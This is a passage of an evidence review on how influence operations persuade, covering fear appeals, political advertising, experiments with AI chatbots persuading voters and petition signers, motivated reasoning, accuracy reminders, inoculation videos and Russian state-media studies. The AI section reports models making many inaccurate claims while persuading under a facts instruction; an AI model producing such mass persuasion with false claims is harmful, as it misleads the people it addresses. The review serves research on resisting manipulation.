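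Telling people to distrust whatever is familiar or popular would therefore lead them to reject many true claims as well. It would be more useful to check whether the sources are independent. Readers can sometimes do this by tracing a story back to the first outlet that published it. They will find it much harder to tell whether one person controls a hundred accounts, but the platform company may be able to find out from login records.

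## Does emotional appeal persuade better than information?

Experiments on headlines measure whether people judge claims correctly, but influence operations often aim to change attitudes, which can shift even when people doubt the claim. If strong emotion stops people from examining a message, as the standard account holds, emotional messages should change attitudes more than informative ones.

The effects of emotion and information are hard to separate because one sentence can carry both. "Your boiler is leaking carbon monoxide" is frightening because of the information in it. Still, many researchers have compared messages that rely mainly on one or the other. Ng, See and Cheung combined 133 samples from 22 countries (29,338 people) in *The influence of affective and cognitive appeals on persuasion outcomes*. They found that appeals to emotion and appeals to beliefs worked about equally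 well in individualistic societies, but that emotional appeals worked better in collectivistic ones. Most of the experiments below come from the United States, Britain and a few other Western countries, so they may understate how well emotional appeals work elsewhere.

### Fear appeals

A fear appeal describes a danger and usually suggests a way to avoid it. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

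The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do about the danger, described the danger as severe and likely to affect them, or asked for a single action, such as getting a vaccination. It was also larger when women made up more of the audience.

Some of these conditions fit badly with the idea that fear works by preventing thought, because a careful person would want to know how bad a danger is, how likely it is and whether anything can be done about it. Some of the comparison groups also saw no message at all, so part of the average effect may come from the information rather than the fear.

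There is much less evidence about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study a flipchart about tetanus worked no better with a fear appeal than without one.

Fear appeals may sometimes backfire, although Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which they did. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, critics argue that such appeals make people defensive.

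Anger at the message seems to be a worse tool for persuasion than fear. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined studies of how people respond when they feel pressured by a message. Across 42 results, angrier people were less persuaded (r = −0.23). An operator using anger to change minds would therefore need to direct it at a third party and away from the messenger.

### Music and images in political advertising

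In *Striking a Responsive Chord*, Brader (2005) separated emotional appeal from wording more cleanly by changing only the music and pictures in a political advertisement. In the summer of 1998, 286 adults in Massachusetts watched a recorded local news programme with an advertisement in the break for one of two real candidates in the upcoming Democratic primary for governor.

Some participants heard a gloomy script over plain pictures of local communities and government buildings, with no music. Others heard the same script with tense music and grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use. A separate experiment used a cheerful script, with or without uplifting music and colourful pictures of children.

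The frightening music and pictures made people 26 percentage points more likely to switch to the advertised candidate, but did not seem to stop them from thinking. People who saw them relied more on their opinions of the candidates' policies and character, and less on their earlier preference. That preference accounted for 2% of the combined influences on their choice in Brader's model, compared with 21% for people who saw the plain version. They were also 21 percentage points more likely to remember a related story from the news programme.

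The cheerful version fits the standard account better. It made people 29 points more likely to say they would definitely vote and 16 points more likely to stick with their earlier preference, but it did not win over more people. It may also have made people less likely to remember the related story (9% versus 22%, p < 0.10).

These experiments had only about 60 people in each group, and another of Brader's analyses casts doubt on the 26-point result. In that analysis, Brader predicted each person's final choice from their earlier preference and the candidate the advertisement supported. The advertisement's coefficient was 0.28 with the frightening music and pictures and 0.09 without them. That difference of 0.19 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.23, so this analysis doesn't confirm that fear made the advertisement more persuasive.

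A much larger set of experiments, published in 2020, found far smaller effects. During the 2016 presidential campaign, the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 real advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for attack and positive advertisements, early and late in the campaign, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

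An attack isn't necessarily more emotional than a positive message, so this was not a direct test of emotion. But professional advertisements are full of the kind of music and pictures that Brader used. If such music and pictures could regularly win over a quarter of viewers, at least some of the 49 advertisements should have had large effects.

Both results could be correct if emotional advertising works better on people who have not made up their minds. Almost everyone in 2016 already had an opinion of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Before they saw the advertisement, only 30% of participants in Brader's study could name the candidate they planned to vote for. If so, emotional advertising would be more useful against an obscure local candidate than against a president.

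### What makes AI persuasive?

Another way to test this is to give an AI model a persuasion strategy and have it talk to thousands of people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

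The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to reframe the issue in terms of the person's moral values, or to use "deep canvassing", in which a canvasser draws out the other person's experiences. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

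Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, which many people have feared would make AI especially manipulative, added less than half a point on average.

However, the instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction, and 62% of them were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. That works out to nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two.

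The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

Rand also worked on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned voters during real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Facts and discussion of policy persuaded people more than discussion of the candidates' personalities, according to Nature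 Asia (2025). When the researchers stopped a model from using facts, it became much less persuasive. In all three countries, models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

These results are evidence against the prediction that emotional messages persuade better, but they aren't decisive. None of the eight instructions in the first study simply told a model to make people angry or afraid. Participants in the election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them suspicious of emotional tactics. The larger effect of AI also can't be attributed to facts alone, because a nine-minute conversation is very different from a 30-second advertisement. In the first study, a conversation persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

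### Changing minds and prompting action

The closest comparison of emotional and factual messages from AI is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which measured both attitudes and behaviour. In the study, AI models encouraged British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. To sign, people had to give their name and email address to the organisation running the petition.

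The researchers compared eight strategies in the second of two experiments, which had 9,950 participants. The emotional one used vivid imagery to provoke empathy and moral outrage. Another gave facts about the issue. In others, the researchers asked people to plan when and how they would act, led them through a series of small commitments, or combined all the techniques.

Facts about the issue were among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. They raised the proportion of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points compared with an unrelated conversation. The combined strategy raised it the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning (21.2) and commitments (20.6). The emotional strategy's effect was therefore between 16.2 and 20.6 points, less than five points more than that of facts.

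The strategies probably affected different people. Conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and raised signing mainly among people who did. A supporter doesn't need more evidence that child poverty is bad, but may need prompting to sign. *Emotional Campaigning in Politics* similarly reports that the emotional influence of political advertisements depended on whether the viewer supported the party behind them. An influence operation might therefore find emotion more useful for mobilising people who already agree than for converting those who don't.

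Hackenburg and colleagues go further and report no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. But they compared only 15 conditions in the first experiment and eight in the second, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Presenting facts also produced about as many signatures as other approaches in the first experiment.

Provoking emotion doesn't guarantee action. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised letters about climate change on American parents. The letters increased empathy but did not consistently change what the parents did.

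Some kinds of information do seem to prompt action. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told an AI model to explain concretely what a gift to Save the Children would achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the model raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. But participants also rated the model as more emotionally engaging than the fundraisers, so information alone may not explain its success.

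### Reasons or the appearance of evidence?

The AI experiments can be read as evidence that people respond to reasons. A longer list of facts gives people more reasons to change their minds, and is more likely to include the one that matters to a given person. If so, the standard account overstates how much persuasion depends on emotion.

The other reading is that people see far more claims than they can check and conclude that the case must be strong. This would also be a form of information overload. People would be calm and interested, but they would rely on the number of claims instead of judging them.

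Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI and human persuaders is relevant to both readings. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. Unrestricted models changed opinions by about 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

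In a 14-minute conversation, the median length in these experiments, a person would have about 23 seconds to evaluate each of 37 claims, even if they spent no time writing replies. Participants also had little idea which claims were false. The proportion of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

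This seems to favour the second reading, but it doesn't rule out the first. A juror who believes a lying witness may still weigh the testimony carefully. People can work out by thinking whether a claim would matter if it were true, but they usually need outside information to find out whether it is true. People in these conversations may have thought about whether the claims mattered without being able to check them. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the better argument can win only if people have reliable information to consider.

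*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used questions about subjects such as physics and found that people who scored low on "need for cognition", meaning that they don't much enjoy thinking hard, were easier to persuade. We would expect this if persuasion worked partly by replacing thought, but these people may also have known less about the subjects.

However, how long the effects lasted suggests that the models' long messages did not leave people less able to think. Persuasion theories predict that opinions formed without much thought fade faster, so if the messages had impaired thinking, the models' effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points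 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The models' effect had not faded faster, but so little of either effect remained that the comparison is imprecise.

### How could an experiment separate them?

None of the AI experiments varied the number of claims alone. Telling a model to use facts also changes its tone and the structure of its arguments, and limiting the speed and length of its responses changes how much people have to read.

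In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a compulsory exam, and made the arguments either strong or weak. Students the exam would not affect were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Among students it might affect, adding strong arguments made the case more persuasive, while adding weak ones made it less so. More information can therefore persuade through its quantity or its quality, depending on how much people care about the subject.

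An experiment on modern persuasion could use the same design with an unfamiliar policy, such as free bus travel. Some people would see five claims and others 25, in texts of equal length. All the claims would be true, but some people would see strong ones (for instance, that traffic fell in towns that tried the policy) and others weak ones (for instance, that buses have large windows). Half the participants would have just enough time to read the text, and half would also have time to look things up. Another group would see five strong claims and a note that 20 more existed.

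| Comparison | If people weigh reasons | If the number of claims is a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 25 strong claims instead of 5 | More persuasion | More persuasion |
| 25 weak claims instead of 5 | Little change, or less persuasion | More persuasion |
| A note that 20 more claims exist | Small increase | Most of the increase that showing them would produce |
| More time to read 25 weak claims | Little change | Less persuasion |

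The first comparison can't distinguish between the two readings, and it is the closest to what the AI studies have measured so far. The second comparison is the most informative.

Researchers could test the standard account at the same time by showing half of each group the text with frightening music and pictures, as Brader did. If fear stops people from reflecting, weak claims should persuade frightened people almost as well as strong ones. If fear makes people more attentive, the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak claims should be wider for them than for people who saw the plain version.

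## Does more reflection protect people, and can it be prompted?

If influence operations work by keeping people from reflecting, then reflective people should be harder to mislead, and getting others to reflect more should protect them. Psychologists disagree about this. In what Martel and colleagues call the classical reasoning account, thinking harder usually brings people closer to the truth. In the motivated cognition account, people reason about politics to defend their own side, so better reasoners just make a better case for it.

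### Are reflective people harder to fool?

In 2019, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether people believe fake news because they reason in order to defend their party or because they don't think enough. They had 3,446 people from Amazon's marketplace for online jobs take the Cognitive Reflection Test and rate the accuracy of real and fake political headlines. People with high scores rated fake headlines that flattered their party as less accurate than people with low scores did. If people reasoned to defend their party, high scorers should have been especially ready to believe those headlines. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for fake news more because they don't think enough than because they are partisan.

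A much larger analysis, *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about headlines. On average, people judged 68% of headlines correctly. Those who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were again better at telling true headlines from false ones, and this association was stronger than the ones for age, education or party. They were also somewhat more likely to call any headline false.

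These are correlations, and Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what the test measures. High scorers might put in more effort, have better shortcuts, or remember more about which sources are reliable. A reminder to think could increase people's effort but not their knowledge. *Need for cognition*, how much a person enjoys thinking hard, is similarly difficult to interpret. According to *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, some studies find that it has little or no consistent link with susceptibility to misinformation once they account for general cognitive ability.

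The benefit also varies by claim. *New study links cognitive style to health misinformation detection* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Joey George asked 508 American adults to judge social media posts about health. People who enjoyed thinking hard did better on 35% of the posts. On another 15%, all political posts about Covid-19, conservatives did worse and enjoying hard thinking made no difference. Neither political leaning nor enjoyment of hard thinking made a difference on the remaining half.

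### The skin cream and the gun ban

The law professor Dan Kahan developed the best-known version of the motivated account. One person's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, so being wrong does that person no harm. But someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues can lose their trust, or even lose work. So it can be sensible for people to believe what their group believes, and skilled reasoners will find better grounds for doing so. Kahan expects this only on the few issues that have become symbols of group loyalty. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

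To test the theory, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. Some participants read about a new cream for skin rashes and saw these numbers:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Many people see that 223 is larger than 75, or larger than 107, and conclude that the cream works. But only about 75% of the patients who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both comparisons would give the wrong answer. For some participants they swapped the column headings, so that the data showed the cream was effective.

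Other participants saw the same four numbers, presented as results from a study of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns showed how many cities had less crime and how many had more. Depending on which column had which heading, the correct answer suited either liberals or conservatives.

The researchers also measured numeracy, meaning both skill with numbers and willingness to use it carefully. Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered the skin-cream question correctly, but only 57% did so on the gun question. On guns, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to be right when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. For less numerate people, the difference was 25 points.

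Kahan's explanation is that numerate people use their skill selectively. A conservative glances at the table, thinks it supports gun control, looks again and finds the mistake. If the table had seemed to support their own view, they would have stopped at the first glance. Someone who thinks this way would carefully expose a fake video that makes their own candidate look bad but accept an equally fake one about the opponent.

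However, the experiment's 20-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points. Checking a surprising result more carefully than an expected one can also be reasonable, and need not be a sign of political bias. A doctor who reads that aspirin causes headaches, for example, should look for a mistake.

### Later versions of the experiment

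Attempts to repeat Kahan's finding have had mixed results. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four successes, including one by Kahan and Peters with 1,596 people and an Australian one about climate change. In their own version, 746 people, most of them British, interpreted data about a strict immigration policy. They had planned to recruit 1,600 but ran short of money. They report that the motivated numeracy effect appeared again, but the most numerate people were not more polarised than the others.

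In 2021, Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication of the original experiment. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, call its findings inconsistent with the original, while other researchers call them mixed. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) found no sign of political bias when 1,114 Americans interpreted data on subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

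Kahan and Peters argued that some attempts had failed because the samples were small and unrepresentative. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) addressed this objection by testing 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, which one of the original authors had confirmed was suitable. The study used Kahan's numbers with five subjects: guns, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

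People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their politics, so they were biased. But numeracy improved their accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, more numerate people even appeared less biased. They were only 2 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with 19 points for less numerate people, although the overall trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

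Yu and Opfer's experiment with 1,000 Americans may explain part of the disagreement. Numeracy increased bias when the researchers grouped people by their existing beliefs about gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity. That fits the idea that good reasoners check results that surprise them. However, Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern and did not find it.

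Yu and Opfer found a simpler way to help people that didn't require them to become less partisan. When they showed the same data as shaded lines instead of a table, accuracy was 75% higher, regardless of people's politics.

### What can each side still claim?

In a meta-analysis, Sultan and colleagues found some support for both accounts. People were more likely to believe headlines that matched their politics, and this bias was slightly stronger among reflective people (estimate 0.16, 95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.24). Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small and did not appear in some large studies.

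But reflective people were also much better at telling true from false. The table combines the two effects by putting the published estimates into the signal detection model. It compares two people who differ by one unit on the analysis's scale of reflection, judging headlines that differ by one unit in how well they suit the person's politics. The percentages are approximate.

| Headline | Less reflective person calls it true | More reflective person calls it true |
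|---|---|---|
| True, suits their politics | 73% | 80% |
| True, goes against their politics | 64% | 66% |
| False, suits their politics | 39% | 23% |
| False, goes against their politics | 33% | 15% |

More reflective people believe far fewer false headlines, even when the headlines favor their own side. This finding is the best evidence for the classical account, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning mainly helps people believe what they want.

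However, the more reflective person is hardly any better at accepting true headlines that go against their politics. Their gap between true headlines that suit their politics and true headlines that don't is 14 points, compared with 9 points for the less reflective person. A defender of the motivated account can reasonably say that reflection makes people harder to fool but doesn't make them fair. Puebla and colleagues also cite research on Covid-19 vaccines in which bias towards one side of the argument was a better predictor than discernment of who would believe misinformation.

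How much reflection protects people from an influence operation depends on the operation's aim. Reflective people should be less likely to believe an invented scandal, but reflective partisans may be just as easily persuaded as other partisans to dismiss an accurate report about their own leader.

### Reminders to think about accuracy

A correlation between reflection and discernment doesn't show that anyone can make people more reflective. Telling people to hide or control their feelings did not help them recognise false headlines, though giving them time to reconsider did. Social media companies can't easily make users take their time, so researchers have looked for less demanding methods.

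The lightest way to prompt reflection is to ask people whether a single headline is accurate. This should help if people share false news mainly through inattention. In a field experiment published in 2021, Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing American websites, asking them to judge the accuracy of one non-political headline. Over the next 24 hours, users who had received the message shared news from slightly more reliable sources.

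Jon Roozenbeek, Alexandra Freeman and Sander van der Linden were less successful when they repeated one of the group's earlier survey experiments, about Covid-19 headlines. They found that the reminder had no effect on their first 701 participants (p = 0.67). After they added 882 more, the effect was significant (p = 0.017) but very small. The difference between people's willingness to share true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the reminder and 0.10 without it. Testing the data twice also makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance, and that p-value isn't adjusted for this.

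In 2022 Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 relevant experiments their group had run, with 26,863 participants. Reminders reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control group. If 30 people in 100 would have shared a false story, about 27 would still share it after a reminder. The effect did not fade significantly as people worked through the headlines, but that took only minutes. Pennycook and Rand found no significant difference by ideology in their pooled data, though other researchers have argued that reminders have little effect on American conservatives.

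The evidence now suggests that reminders to think about accuracy have a real but small effect on sharing. The advertisements that Lin, Garro and colleagues ran on Twitter also had a small effect. Reminders are cheap enough to repeat, but they can only prompt people to use what they already know. Someone who is convinced that a fabricated story is true can think about its accuracy and still share it.

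### Explaining a judgement

Lisa Fazio tested a more demanding prompt in 2020. About 500 Americans rated how likely they would be to share a series of true and false political headlines. Half first had to explain how they knew each headline was true or false.

In the control group, 57% of people were at least somewhat likely to share one or more of the false headlines, compared with 39% of those who had to explain themselves. Explaining did not reduce their willingness to share true headlines. It reduced the sharing of false headlines more when the headlines were new to people, which suggests it helps most before a claim becomes familiar.

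This effect looks larger than that of a single reminder, but the two studies used different measures. People also had to write an explanation for every headline, which few would put up with on their phones. Fazio measured intentions during one session, so the experiment can't show whether people keep questioning headlines once nobody asks them to.

### Videos about emotional manipulation

Roozenbeek and colleagues took a different approach in 2022, based on inoculation. Just as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ, an inoculation video shows people a harmless example of a manipulative technique so that they can recognise it later. The team made five videos of about 90 seconds each. One covered emotionally manipulative language, and the others covered techniques such as scapegoating and false choices.

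In six experiments with 6,464 people, those who had watched a video about a manipulation technique were better at recognising it in invented social media posts than those who had watched an unrelated video. The researchers then ran videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked 22,632 users one test question. Users who had seen an advertisement were asked within about a day, and were about five percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those who had not. In later experiments by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, the effects of such videos could last for a month, but they faded as people forgot the content, and a reminder helped to restore them.

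Google has shown videos about emotional manipulation to millions of people, according to Phillips and colleagues. The videos are based on the standard account that emotions such as outrage distract people from the evidence, so people need to learn to notice when someone is provoking them.

But recognising manipulation is different from recognising falsehood, because a true report of a massacre may use emotional language and a false report about a vaccine may read like a medical journal. Phillips and colleagues also found that even people without training usually believe a claim less when its wording is emotional.

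Pennycook and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 7,286 people to test whether a video about emotional manipulation and reminders to think about accuracy help people tell true headlines from false ones. They took true and false claims from real news and wrote each with and without emotional manipulation. The video helped people spot the manipulation, but neither the video nor the reminders alone improved their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Combining the two did improve it, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines.

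One plausible explanation is that the video teaches people a skill and the reminder tells them what to use it for. Without the reminder, viewers may look for emotional words and forget to ask whether the claim is true. The result suggests that teaching people to notice emotion is not enough, contrary to what the standard account implies.

### Does training just make people distrust everything?

A course could reduce belief in false headlines just by making people more skeptical of all headlines. Suppose it turned the trusting reader from the signal detection example, who believed 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, into the wary reader, who believed 60% and 20%. Belief in false headlines would halve, so the course would look successful in an experiment that used only false headlines, but discernment would not improve. In a feed with 19 true headlines for every false one, this person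 would reject 19 more true headlines for each extra false one they rejected.

Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham, cited by Sultan and colleagues, reanalysed experiments on games that teach players how misinformation works. They found that an apparent improvement in spotting misinformation came entirely from a greater tendency to call things false. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues reported similar results from the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but they also made true claims less credible.

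Supporters of inoculation can point to a 2025 analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues, which used signal detection theory to combine data from 33 inoculation experiments involving about 37,000 participants. Training improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable items and did not make them more suspicious in general. But many inoculation experiments use invented posts that are unreliable because they are manipulative, not because they are false, so people could do well on these tests and still struggle to recognize a lie that is stated calmly.

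General distrust is therefore a risk, but not inevitable. Explaining a judgement made people less willing to share false headlines without changing their willingness to share true ones, and the video combined with a reminder increased belief in true news. Both drew attention to whether a particular claim was true, whereas warnings that misinformation is everywhere give people a reason to doubt every claim equally.

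### Six weeks with Russian state television

Nearly all of these experiments involved people who can choose from many independent news sources. In Russia, most people get their news from state-controlled outlets. Shirikov (2024) found that Russians could tell true stories from false ones fairly well. In the underlying study, supporters of President Vladimir Putin were less likely to believe stories critical of the government, whether true or false, while Putin's critics were less likely to believe pro-government ones.

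In an article for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, Anton Shirikov and Georgiy Syunyaev describe how they tried in autumn 2023 to make Russians think harder about state television without telling them it was biased. A direct warning from Western researchers could have looked like political interference, so they presented the study as a series of simple exercises. Participants watched news segments and counted how often these showed Russia, its officials and other countries in a good or bad light.

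The participants completed 16 exercises over four weeks. One group analysed Rossiya-1, the main state channel, and Kultura, an arts channel. Another compared Rossiya-1 with RTVI, a private, more balanced channel. The control group analysed only Kultura, so it did the same kind of careful counting without political news. Two weeks after the last exercise, the researchers asked everyone about politics and the media.

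Both groups that had analysed Rossiya-1 noticed that it favoured the government and still remembered this weeks later. According to *Still Watching, Less Persuaded*, which reports results for 1,176 people, both groups also supported the regime less than the control group did. But they trusted state media as much as before. An earlier version of the paper, *Puncturing the Propaganda Bubble*, adds that the exercises improved media literacy and awareness of the news.

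Comparing the two channels also made people more likely to name RTVI as a source of news. By the end, 23% of them did, versus 9% in the other two groups, and they considered RTVI less biased than other participants did. The exercises evidently didn't make people distrust all news, since trust rose in one channel and stayed the same in the other.

The two accounts of the experiment differ on whether people watched more state television. The paper reports no change, but the article gives figures of 72% for the control group and 77% to 78% for the other groups. The article suggests that the exercises may have made people more interested in news generally.

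These results offer some support for the idea that reflection protects people, but reflection may not explain all of the change. The researchers found evidence that people paid closer attention to familiar channels and also got more news from non-government sources. Someone who turned against the war in Ukraine might have done so because of what they learned from RTVI. The changes in political views were also self-reported, in a country where criticising the government can be dangerous, and Shirikov and Syunyaev describe them as "not dramatic but tangible". Taking part required a few hours of attention, far more than most people would give to a training video.

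The effects were also largely confined to people who already had doubts. Putin's supporters recognised the slant of Rossiya-1 as well as his critics did, but they did not change what they watched or what they thought of the government. In *Propaganda That Sells*, Shirikov similarly found in a survey that most people agreed state outlets were not independent or neutral but still believed they reported the news accurately. These viewers already saw the bias and were not bothered by it, so prompting them to look for it would probably achieve little.

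## What effects have real influence operations been shown to have?

In experiments, propaganda that Russian state outlets had published usually made people angrier, but its effects on trust and other attitudes were less consistent. The best field study of Russia's 2016 campaign found no measurable link between Americans seeing it on Twitter and changing their attitudes or vote, although a survey of that size could miss a small effect.

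### Russian state media in Sweden and the Netherlands

Until the European Union banned them in March 2022, the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik published many articles telling Europeans that their countries were in trouble. *Cognitive and Emotional Responses to Russian State-Sponsored Media Narratives in International Audiences* (Hoyle, Wagnsson and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of story. "Destruction" narratives portray a country as weak and chaotic, for example by describing police who can't cope with crime. "Suppression" narratives portray it as morally deviant. One article in the study mocked the Church of Sweden for preparing gender-neutral hymns.

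In four experiments, some participants read two real Russian articles about their own country, without being told the articles were Russian. Others read neutral facts on the same subjects. Everyone then rated their emotions and their trust in others on seven-point scales.

| Country and narrative | People | Predicted effects that appeared | Predicted effects that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, destruction | 340 | More anger | More fear, less trust in institutions |
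| Sweden, suppression | 353 | More anger and disgust | More shame, less trust in other social groups |
| Netherlands, destruction | 366 | More anger and fear, less trust in institutions | None |
| Netherlands, suppression | 375 | More shame and disgust | More anger, less trust in other social groups |

Seven of the ten predictions about emotion held, but only one of the four about trust did. The researchers also predicted that the articles would work by making people feel that their country faced a threat, either to its physical safety and economy or to its values. None of those predictions held, because the articles did not significantly change how threatened people felt. The questions about threat may have been too general for two articles to affect the answers.

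The comparison group read bare facts, so the experiments show that the way Russian outlets told these stories affected readers' emotions. They don't show that Russian propaganda is unusually powerful, because they included no comparison with something like a Swedish tabloid's article about crime, which might make readers just as angry.

It is also unclear what people were angry about. A Swede might be angry with the Church for changing its hymns, or angry at the article's sneering tone towards the Church. The researchers point out that the Kremlin might welcome either reaction if it wants to create tension, but only the first would mean that the article had persuaded anyone.

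### Two kinds of anger in Latvia

About 37% of people in Latvia speak Russian as their main language, which makes it a good place to compare how different audiences react to the same propaganda. For *Life through grey-tinted glasses* (2023), Hoyle, Wagnsson and colleagues gave ethnic Latvians and Russian speakers two articles from Sputnik Latvia in their own language. One said that Latvia's army couldn't find recruits and that the country depended on the United States for protection. The other reported outrage over an orphanage worker's low pay. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

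| | Anger after neutral texts | Anger after Sputnik | Political trust after neutral texts | Political trust after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic Latvians (381 people) | 3.10 | 4.45 | 3.44 | 3.19 |
| Russian speakers (384 people) | 3.92 | 4.69 | 2.23 | 2.02 |

Anger rose significantly among both Russian speakers and ethnic Latvians. In the researchers' statistical model, political trust fell significantly only among Russian speakers. But the simple averages in the table fell by about the same amount in both groups, and a formal test detected no difference between the groups in the overall pattern of effects. The study is therefore weak evidence that Sputnik undermines trust more easily among Russian speakers than among ethnic Latvians.

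There is better evidence that the two groups were angry for different reasons. The researchers also had eight ethnic Latvians and, separately, seven Russian speakers discuss the same articles. Both groups quickly guessed that the articles were pro-Kremlin. The Latvians dismissed them as "nonsense", while several Russian speakers said that the origin made no difference to their opinion. These groups were tiny, but Russian speakers in the experiment also found the articles more accurate and agreed with them more than Latvians did.

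Some of the anger seems to have come from people who rejected what they read, as in the Austrian survey on Covid-19. Anger rose more among ethnic Latvians, the group that agreed less with the articles.

#### A narrative of persecution

In *Weapons of mass division*, Hoyle, Powell and colleagues (2024) studied another of Sputnik Latvia's themes, that the Latvian state persecutes Russian speakers. It appeared in 80 of the 300 articles they examined from the three months before the ban. They based their predictions on the rejection-identification model, according to which discrimination harms people's well-being but also makes them identify more strongly with their own group, which partly repairs the harm.

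The researchers asked 268 Russian speakers to read either two Sputnik articles or neutral texts. Those who read Sputnik reported more discrimination against themselves and their group (4.96 versus 4.38 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations) and identified slightly more strongly as Russian speakers (4.22 versus 4.00, or 0.25 standard deviations). The articles had no significant effect on well-being, measured as the self-esteem people get from their groups, and made no meaningful difference to people's sense of belonging in Latvia.

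The message may have been too familiar to hurt. When the researchers asked a discussion group whether the articles were upsetting, one man said no, "because we have heard it so many times for 30 years". Another possibility is that self-esteem changes only after months of reading such articles, which an experiment with two articles could not detect.

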